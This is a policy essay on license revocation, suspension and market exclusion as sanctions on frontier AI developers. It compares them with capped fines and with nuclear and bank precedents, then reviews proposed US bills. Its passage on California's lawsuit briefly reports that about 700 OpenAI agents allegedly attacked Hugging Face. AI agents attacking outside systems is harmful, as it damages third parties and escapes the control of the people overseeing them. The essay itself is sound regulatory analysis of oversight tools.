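# License revocation and loss of market access as sanctions on AI developers

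## Why would a regulator want a penalty stronger than a fine?

An exclusion sanction removes a firm's permission or ability to operate, sell or buy, instead of taking money from it. Bank and nuclear regulators have held such powers for decades, and so have the agencies that buy from government contractors. Their use against AI developers is recent. In 2026 the US government took two such steps against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An order in June took two models offline for 18 days, and the Pentagon excluded the company as a supplier. The laws written specifically for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely mainly on fines.

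### What a developer can lose

A frontier developer needs permission, customers, compute and capital. Permission can be an explicit license, like a bank's, or simply the absence of a law against what the firm does. Customers bring revenue, but a developer with many users may still depend on a few sales channels and large customers for much of it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, citing the company's stock-market prospectus, that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that train and run the models, and capital pays for this and other costs until revenue can. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on compute and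 infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

A fine takes capital, which the leading developers have so far been able to replace. The exclusion sanctions go after the other three.

License revocation permanently withdraws a permission that a firm legally needs for an activity. Suspension withdraws it temporarily, usually until the firm meets stated conditions. Either one makes it illegal for the firm to continue the activity, however much it is willing to pay.

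Debarment prevents a firm from receiving new government contracts for a set period, so the firm loses one customer, though a large one. A US supply chain risk designation can reach further. It is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets agencies exclude that supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts, so other contractors may have to stop using its products in that work. An order to withdraw from a market cuts a firm off from every customer in a territory, public or private. The European Union has a power of this kind over AI models.

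A government can restrict a developer's access to compute through its suppliers. A denial order from the US Commerce Department bars a named firm from receiving goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on that company without public rulemaking. A company without the required license must stop the activity until it gets one, even though the letter is not formally a ban. A government could also forbid cloud companies to rent compute to a developer, which would most hurt a firm that owns few data centers.

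### When a fine becomes a price

The usual account of deterrence starts from an inequality. Let *G* be the firm's gain from breaking a rule, *p* the probability of punishment and *L* the loss that the punishment inflicts. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*G* < *p* × *L*

Developers often gain from breaking a rule because they save money, for example by skipping a safety test or releasing a model early. Suppose a test costs $5 million in staff time and delayed sales, and a firm that skips it has a one-in-four chance of being punished. The penalty then has to exceed $20 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the firm saves money by skipping the test even when punishment is certain, so it budgets for the fine and goes ahead.

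California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. It applies to large developers that fail to publish required documents, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report a serious incident or break their own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial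 year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

Anthropic, for example, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan reported, or about $185 million a day. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that sum, third quarter of 2026 |
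|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a turnover of $33.2 billion | about $1 billion | 5.4 days |

The European figure is much larger, but it slightly overstates the penalty, because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover. A fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was only about $2.6 billion. Three percent of that is $78 million. Even if the last quarter of 2025 had matched the first three combined, the cap would have been less than one day's revenue in the summer of 2026. Last year's turnover is a poor measure of what a company can afford when it grows thirteenfold in a year.

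These ratios are an imperfect guide to how much a fine deters. Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Several violations can bring several fines. The New York duties also come on top of other law, so a developer whose model injures people may face damages as well. A firm that violates the law may also lose staff. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, may leave if they feel the company is not living up to it. All of this raises *L*, but the regulator controls none of it, and the statutory penalty is still very small compared with the harm at issue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and its maximum fine is a thousandth of that $1 billion.

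Legislators could answer part of the case against today's fines by raising them, without excluding any developer from the market. In both states, they lowered them instead. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes a tenfold cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of compute. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones.

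Prosecutors can also seek penalties under other laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a July incident in which, according to the complaint, about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state wants each of two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation of its Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, the court would have to find about 27,000 violations by each defendant for the penalties to equal one day's revenue.

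The suit's other demands may matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would reduce *G* instead of raising *L*. That alone is a weak deterrent, because a firm that loses its gain only when caught still comes out ahead on average. Bonta also wants binding orders to stop the practices, which go beyond a fine. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

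Exclusion from a market can be a stronger deterrent than a fine because it cuts revenue directly. If Anthropic lost all its sales for 30 days at its third-quarter pace, it would forgo about $5.5 billion while many of its costs continued. The Associated Press put its commitments due over the following 12 months at $70 billion. A 1% chance of such a month has an expected cost of about $55 million, compared with $3 million if New York's highest fine were certain. Real exclusions are usually narrower than a complete stop, so this estimate is an upper bound.

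A regulator may also want a penalty that takes effect quickly. Theorists since Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham have listed the speed of punishment as a factor in deterrence, alongside its certainty and severity, though they have studied it much less. An attorney general has to win a civil action to collect a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its answer, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Some exclusion orders take effect on the day a company receives them, which appeals to regulators but worries anyone who thinks the regulator may be wrong.

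### What money cannot do

Even if a legislature set very high fines, a firm could not pay more than it owns. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity, including an available credit line, at the end of September 2026, far more than any fine in the laws above. Press reports before the company's planned stock-market listing put its target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion loses the same $2 trillion whether its model does $3 trillion of damage or $30 trillion, so its owners have no financial reason to take extra care against the larger disaster. A developer close to bankruptcy reaches this limit much sooner, and may decide to gamble because it has little left to lose to a fine.

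Exclusion lets a regulator threaten more of the shareholders' stake than a fine can, and do so earlier, although shareholders still can't lose more than that stake. Most of a valuation like Anthropic's consists of profits that investors expect in later years. A court would struggle to collect those profits as a fine, but a regulator can stop the company from earning them by revoking its license or market access. The regulator can also act when a developer skips a test or files a false report, before any disaster, while the company is still solvent and has something to lose.

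The other argument is incapacitation, which means preventing further violations by removing the means to commit them rather than by discouraging them. A company can pay a fine and keep a dangerous model on the market, but a suspension order, if obeyed, takes the model off the market whether the company's managers are greedy, careless or mistaken about the risk. Legal scholars have neglected the idea for corporations. In *Corporate Incapacitation*, a reply to an article by W. Robert Thomas, Diamantis (2019) agrees with Thomas that scholars of corporate criminal law should think more creatively about incapacitation, and objects to the habit of treating companies as economic mechanisms that only deterrence can control. Diamantis also distinguishes incapacitation as a tool from incapacitation as a justification for punishment. A regulator may well need the tool to stop a hazard, even if it makes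 no claim that the firm deserves to suffer.

How well each sanction prevents further harm depends on where the danger lies. Suspending permission to run a model takes that model out of service. Debarment from government contracts protects government systems but leaves the model available to everyone else. Cutting off new chips slows the training of the next model but does little about the one already in service. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no order to the developer can recall the copies.

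### The enforcement pyramid

In the best-known theory of how severe sanctions help, the regulator should hardly ever need to use them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the broad base, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade. If that fails, it sends warning letters and then seeks civil penalties. Criminal penalties and the loss of the license are at the narrow top. The regulator starts at the bottom with every firm, moves up only when a firm resists, and moves back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to tit for tat, the strategy in repeated games of cooperating until the other side stops.

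The mild measures at the base of the pyramid work because of the severe penalties at the top. A firm that receives a polite request knows the regulator can escalate, so it has reason to settle early, and the regulator can save its effort for the few firms that do not. *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) states that soft measures bring compliance as long as the regulator is able and willing to escalate to a severe response. Later versions of the pyramid match its levels to kinds of firm. Persuasion suits firms that want to do right, deterrence suits those that calculate whether compliance is in their interest, and incapacitation is for those too incompetent or irrational to respond to either.

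Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite (2018) is more guarded about deterrence in general, conceding that there is little evidence it reduces crime and defending it partly as a way to motivate strategies that work better. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the "benign big gun", the idea that a fearsome top sanction makes for gentle regulation below, as a general theory of social action. The evidence there comes from political struggles, in which nonviolent movements have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. Licensing a company is very different, but the evidence suggests that a harsh top sanction can provoke resistance as well as compliance.

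The American state laws do not fit the pyramid well. SB 53 requires disclosure and reporting and provides for fines, but it has no stronger sanction. New York comes slightly closer to requiring permission to operate, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The heavier American sanctions come from export control and procurement law, and the officials who administer them do not administer the fines, so a developer cannot easily see how a warning about a safety report would lead, step by step, to exclusion.

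The sanction at the top of the pyramid may be too severe to use. Daniels (2012) uses the term "regulatory nuke" for a power that can destroy a company or shake a whole sector, and is therefore politically unavailable to the agency in all but the most extreme situations. The inequality can reflect this if *p* is split into *d*, the chance that the regulator detects and proves the violation, and *u*, the chance that it then uses the sanction. The firm now complies when *G* < *d* × *u* × *L*. Closing a large developer would also hurt its customers, its employees and perhaps the government, so *u* is likely to fall as *L* rises.

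The chance of use, *u*, need not be high. If closure would cost the firm $100 billion and the regulator proves half of all violations, a *u* just above 2% is enough to outweigh a $1 billion gain from violating. But if the firm's managers are sure that no government would close a company it depends on, they will treat *u* as zero and the threat will not deter them. A one-month suspension of one model is a much smaller penalty, but it may deter them more because they can imagine it happening.

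## How are licenses withdrawn from nuclear operators and banks?

Nuclear and bank regulators can end a company's right to operate, but they rarely do this to a large one. They are much more willing to shut a reactor or restrict a bank until its owner fixes the problem, and the owner usually keeps the license throughout.

### The steps in nuclear law

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, gives the NRC four grounds for revoking one:

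- The company made a material false statement in its application.
- The NRC learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.
- The company fails to build or run the plant as its license requires.
- The company breaks the act or any NRC regulation.

The last ground, read literally, would cover almost any operator, because inspectors record minor violations all the time. The act permits but does not require revocation.

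A case normally begins with a notice of violation. If the company's reply is inadequate, the NRC can demand that it explain why it should keep its license, according to *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Lawyers traditionally call this an order to show cause, although the current rule does not use the phrase. The NRC can then issue an order that states the charges and proposes to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The company has 20 days to answer under oath and to demand a hearing.

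The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. The company may ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on suspicion or error. It must produce evidence for this, and the NRC staff must then show that they have adequate evidence for acting at once. According to the eCFR text, the presiding officer may not pause the order in the meantime, so the company must comply while it challenges the order. A ruling in the company's favor has no effect until the commissioners act on it.

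Revocation is slower because the act gives a hearing to anyone whose interest the decision may affect, and the NRC must follow the general federal rule on withdrawing licenses. Under that rule, the NRC must first give the company written notice and a chance to comply, unless the conduct was willful or safety requires faster action. At the hearing, the NRC has to prove that the company should lose its license.

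Under provisions Congress enacted in 1954, the NRC can immediately take back special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, after revoking a license. If the public needs the plant, the NRC can take possession and have it operated until someone else has a license, paying just compensation for its use. The NRC can therefore revoke a company's license without cutting off the public's electricity.

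### Stopping reactors without revoking licenses

In its first 28 years, the NRC issued one enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Yet *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, counted 51 outages of more than a year at 41 reactors. The NRC did not order all of these, since a company may shut a plant itself or agree with the NRC to keep it shut. The group blamed the outages on violations that the NRC had failed to catch while they were small.

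The NRC's sanctions are mild in an ordinary year. In 2025 it took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions, 56 of which were notices of violation without a fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Proposed fines totaled $203,400, none of it from reactor licensees. The agency sorts reactors into five performance categories, and the fifth means shutdown. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

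This looks a lot like the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite, with frequent persuasion and very rare use of the top sanction. The figures alone can't show whether operators behave well because they fear a shutdown or whether the regulator is lenient. Two plants that the NRC kept shut provide better evidence.

### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

Milder sanctions had failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Between 1970 and 1987 the NRC issued the plant eight notices of violation, and its operator, Philadelphia Electric, paid $485,000 in penalties, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989). In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty, and the agency held a conference with the company about it. A year later the NRC criticized the plant's management, proposed another fine and wrote to the company's chairman.

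On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators at a nuclear plant had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already down for refueling. Investigators had found that for at least five months staff had at times slept or neglected their duties, especially on the night shift, and that managers either knew or should have known.

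The company kept its license but could not restart either reactor until the NRC had approved a plan. It submitted one in August 1987. In October the NRC put its review on hold because the plan did not address the company's failure to find its own problems or connect the proposed fixes to the causes of those problems. The company reorganized its nuclear business as a separate division. In March 1988 its chairman and its president retired, and a new chief executive and a new head of nuclear operations took over. The NRC accepted the revised plan that October in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Its commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant reopen.

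The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That was about 200 times the accompanying fine of $1.25 million, which was then the largest in the NRC's history. The NRC's staff wrote that the cost of the shutdown should already have sent a clear message to the whole industry, but they wanted a fine as well to increase the deterrent.

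The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The NRC considered revoking their licenses but decided against it. By then the company had removed the shift superintendents from licensed work and retrained the rest, and the NRC concluded that keeping some experienced operators would make the reactor safer. The company had replaced its leadership but kept much of its technical staff. Of the 39 control-room operators in April 1989, 24 had been there at the time of the shutdown.

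### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2004

The case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio began with a shutdown that the NRC did not order. Another plant had found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, and in August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by December 31 or justify waiting. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling stop at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of December, but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February.

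In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with great uncertainty, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

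The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also accused the agency of demanding absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners. Meserve wrote that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC then knew about the corrosion, and the commissioners had no doubt that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date.

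Meserve is right that the staff could not weigh damage they didn't know about, but GAO found that even their risk estimate, which was flawed and too low, exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, so it used its guidance on license amendments, and it did not document its reasons for more than a year. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to close a plant, and the NRC replied that it already had enough. However much the cost to FirstEnergy influenced the NRC, it spent months negotiating over a difference of a few weeks, even though it had clear legal power to act.

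Once the damage was known, the NRC was much firmer, though it still did not order a shutdown. It sent FirstEnergy a letter confirming that the company had agreed to get NRC approval before restarting. A special panel then drew up a checklist that covered the damaged lid, other safety systems and the plant's management. FirstEnergy installed a new lid and replaced the plant's managers. By the time the NRC allowed a restart in March 2004, the shutdown and the preparations for reopening had cost about $640 million. Fines came to more than $5 million from the NRC and $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC made extra inspections until 2009.

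Dennis Kucinich, a member of Congress from Ohio, had petitioned the NRC in February 2003 to revoke FirstEnergy's license for Davis-Besse. He argued that the company should have to apply for a new license and prove that the whole plant was safe. He also alleged a double standard, because the NRC had revoked or suspended the licenses of smaller firms that handle nuclear materials. The NRC replied in its *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2003) that the test was whether a company was able and willing to comply, and that FirstEnergy had shown no sign of being unable or unwilling. Only one of the eight cases Kucinich cited had ended in revocation, and that firm had refused to comply despite ample opportunity. The NRC added that revocation would not improve public safety in the short term because Davis-Besse was already shut.

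Shutting a reactor down without revoking its license works well as incapacitation, since revoking the license of an idle reactor makes it no safer. It works less well as deterrence. If willingness to repair the plant protects the license, an operator can expect to keep it after almost any violation, provided it cooperates once caught. It has to fear the cost of a long shutdown instead, which at both plants was far more than the fines.

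### How a bank loses its charter

A US bank needs a charter to operate and, in practice, deposit insurance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks, and states charter the others. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each type of account.

The FDIC can terminate a bank's deposit insurance if the bank engages in unsafe practices, is in an unsafe condition or has broken the law. It first notifies the bank's main supervisor, normally at least 30 days ahead, so that the supervisor can get the problem corrected. It then notifies the bank and holds a hearing. If the FDIC terminates the insurance, existing deposits stay insured for between six months and two years, which gives depositors time to move their money. Few depositors would stay with an uninsured bank, so most banks that lost their insurance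 would close.

Congress created a more direct threat after the scandal at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI had its legal home in Luxembourg, ran its business mostly from London and had another large unit in the Cayman Islands, so no single supervisor saw all of it. In January 1990 it pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money but kept operating. On July 5, 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England, regulators in several countries closed it together. BCCI had about $20 billion in reported assets, much of it fictitious or missing, and no healthy bank was ready to take over its deposits. Depositors lost access to their money, and many waited years for the liquidators to recover part of it. First American, a Washington bank that BCCI had secretly controlled, however, stayed open under a court-appointed trustee until another bank bought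 it.

Under the Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992, when the attorney general notifies the Comptroller of the Currency that a national bank has been convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller must begin proceedings to terminate its charter and schedule a hearing. For some lesser offenses, such as failing to keep an adequate program against money laundering, the Comptroller may choose whether to begin proceedings. After a hearing, the Comptroller can still let the bank keep its charter. The decision must take into account how far senior managers were involved, what controls the bank had, whether it cooperated, what it has fixed since, and whether closing it would leave the local community short of banking services. The last factor favors banks with many customers. No large bank has lost its charter under the act.

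US regulators usually close a bank through receivership. The authority that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, most often because the bank is failing, although a money-laundering conviction is also a legal ground. The FDIC takes control, usually on a Friday, and tries to sell the deposits and some of the loans to a healthy bank. If it has no buyer ready, it can run the business through a temporary "bridge bank". California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and depositors could withdraw their money on Monday. First Citizens bought most of the business about two weeks later. Shareholders are paid last and normally lose everything. Customers can keep using their accounts, so the government can close a bank without punishing them.

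### TD Bank and Wells Fargo

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate anti-money-laundering laws. According to the Justice Department, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The bank and its US parent agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and three regulators, and accepted an outside monitor. The Comptroller of the Currency also barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in combined assets, and could lower that limit if they missed deadlines for fixing their controls.

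TD kept its charter. Its plea did not trigger a compulsory hearing because prosecutors had charged the bank under the general federal conspiracy law, and the 1992 act requires a hearing only after a conviction under the money-laundering statutes themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the choice of charge had shielded the bank. Prosecutors had been even more lenient with HSBC in 2012, when they agreed to defer prosecution and sought no conviction. In both cases, prosecutors could avoid the severe sanction before the official with the power to impose it had to make a decision. A legislature that wants a credible threat therefore has to consider what triggers the sanction as well as how severe it is.

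The growth cap on TD had a precedent in February 2018, when the Federal Reserve forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the Federal Reserve wanted better risk management and stronger oversight by the board. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it could expand one part of its business only by shrinking or holding back another. The cap would last until the bank had carried out its reforms and outside reviewers had checked them. The Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025. Over the same period, JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

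A cap like this is a credible threat because the regulator can impose it without frightening depositors, and it costs the bank more the longer the bank delays. However, this cap lasted seven years, which could mean either that the repairs were very hard or that the pressure was weaker than it looked. The cap also did nothing to stop the bank's existing business from harming customers in the meantime.

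### The same conditions at an AI developer

Nuclear and bank regulators can use these powers partly because they have people on site. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, and the largest banks have examiners who work there full-time. Their presence doesn't guarantee that problems are caught early. The shutdown at Peach Bottom followed a tip, nearly two years after an inspector had seen a similar lapse. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw boric acid on the reactor lid and in clogged air monitors but didn't realize what it meant, even though the industry had known for about three decades that the acid could corrode reactor parts.

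At an AI developer, much of the evidence is in training records, test results, usage logs and internal messages. An examiner with a legal right to see these could read them from almost anywhere, so access should be easier to arrange than at a reactor. Interpreting them would be harder, because the signs that a model has become dangerous are much less familiar than those of corrosion, and many of the people who understand them best work for the developers. The state laws in California and New York rely mainly on what developers publish and report.

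The license also needs clear limits. A reactor license covers a particular unit, and inspectors can check the plant against the license's technical specifications. A bank charter belongs to one legal entity, whose capital supervisors can measure. An AI model's weights, by contrast, can run in many data centers and serve thousands of different products, and developers replace their models every few months. A regulator could withdraw permission for the company, for one model or for a particular use, and each withdrawal would stop different activities. If the license does not state what the developer may do, the regulator will struggle to prove that the developer went beyond it.

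The third condition is a successor that can take over the business. Another company with enough chips could copy a developer's weights in hours and serve them. Taking over the staff and the compute contracts would be harder, because staff can leave and the contracts may need the supplier's consent to transfer. A successor to Anthropic would also face its enormous spending commitments. Customers might need a successor less than bank depositors do, because many could switch to a rival's model. They would have to retest their products, though, and the rival would need spare capacity.

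A new owner helps only if the old owner was the problem. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, new managers could run the same reactors safely. But if an AI model is itself dangerous, it stays dangerous when a better-run company buys it. A regulator would then have to withdraw the model whoever owned it, and the buyer would get only the staff and the compute.

Steps short of revocation have to suit the speed of the industry. The reactors at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse were still valuable after two years of idleness. A model taken offline for two years would be obsolete, and its developer would have lost its customers to rivals and perhaps much of its staff, so a suspension of that length would amount to revocation. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a long reactor shutdown may be a few weeks, and the regulator would need to agree on repairs and check them within that time. The NRC approved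 Philadelphia Electric's revised plan for Peach Bottom 14 months after the company's first plan. Repairs to a model would also be harder to check. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could inspect a new steel lid. An AI developer can show that a retrained model passes the test it failed, but that is weaker evidence that the model will behave safely in situations the test did not cover.

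## What license could an AI developer lose?

As of December 2026, American AI developers have no license to lose, because no federal or state law requires them to get one before training or releasing a frontier model. Before officials could revoke a developer's license, as nuclear and bank regulators can, a legislature would have to create the license and decide what it covers.

The disclosure statement that New York will require resembles a license in form, although the state does not judge whether the company deserves to operate. The federal order of June 2026 was informal licensing, because it treated two released models as if they needed official approval. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the US government now has the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model.

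Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State legislators also face opposition from Washington. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

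### Whom the FRONTIER Act would license

One federal bill includes a license, but it would be for outside assessors, not AI developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including members of both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license these assessors, called "independent verification organizations", to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A developer would have to hire one if, over the past three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

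The department would have to revoke an assessor's license if, for example, the assessor lost its independence from the AI industry or models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. In the second case, the assessor could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. The license would be the main control on assessors, because the bill shields them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone.

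A developer that ignored the assessor's recommendations would have no license to lose. It would have to report what it was doing about them, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report, but the text does not expressly require it to follow them.

Large developers would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, by filing a statement of their names, offices, main owners and contacts and paying a fee. Unlike a licensing law, the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing or canceling a registration. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, an amount Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

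### Suspension without a license

The bill's strongest power over developers is an emergency order. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, its release or its use inside the company if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has three stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
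2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. The secretary then has to decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can follow with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable if the secretary makes a new finding on current facts.

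A court could not block the provisional order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A developer could therefore lose a model for a month and a half before any judge weighed the evidence. But the secretary would have to state in the order the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer met them.

A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. A rich developer might pay the fine and keep disobeying, but its executives could also face up to 10 years in prison for a willful violation.

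The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could make a small change to a suspended model and release it under another name. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

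The bill would prevent states from licensing developers on similar grounds. It forbids states to impose several kinds of new obligations on developers, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk that they get approval before training or releasing a model.

A House bill unveiled after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. If Congress does not pass the act by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, a member will have to reintroduce it.

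### Permission to train

Most proposals to license the developers themselves date from 2023. Early advocates pointed to aviation, drugs, power generation and banking, where a company needs permission before it does something dangerous. They also warned that premature rules could lock in bad standards and protect the largest firms. They wanted licensing only where the potential harm was very large and milder rules looked inadequate. Their proposals differ in what a regulator could take away.

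A license to train would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before it was finished. The United States already controls some activities this early. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most laboratories that hold certain deadly pathogens must register with the government.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides AI development into acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it, and argues for requirements at every stage. Under one version, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train there and another to release the result. Other proposals would build the license into the chips. Smith's main reason for starting so early was theft. If a data center has weak security, a foreign government can steal a model during training, before a license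 that covers only its release would apply.

The most detailed plan is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving aircraft designs. Before training, a developer would apply for a Training Authorization, which would specify the data centers, the amount of compute, the security measures and the timetable. The developer would also have to forecast the model's capabilities at several points in training, test the model at each point and revise the forecast if it was wrong.

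A regulator could halt training if a model's results differed enough from the developer's forecast, for example if the model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further. Because a halt would be expensive, developers would have a reason to forecast honestly.

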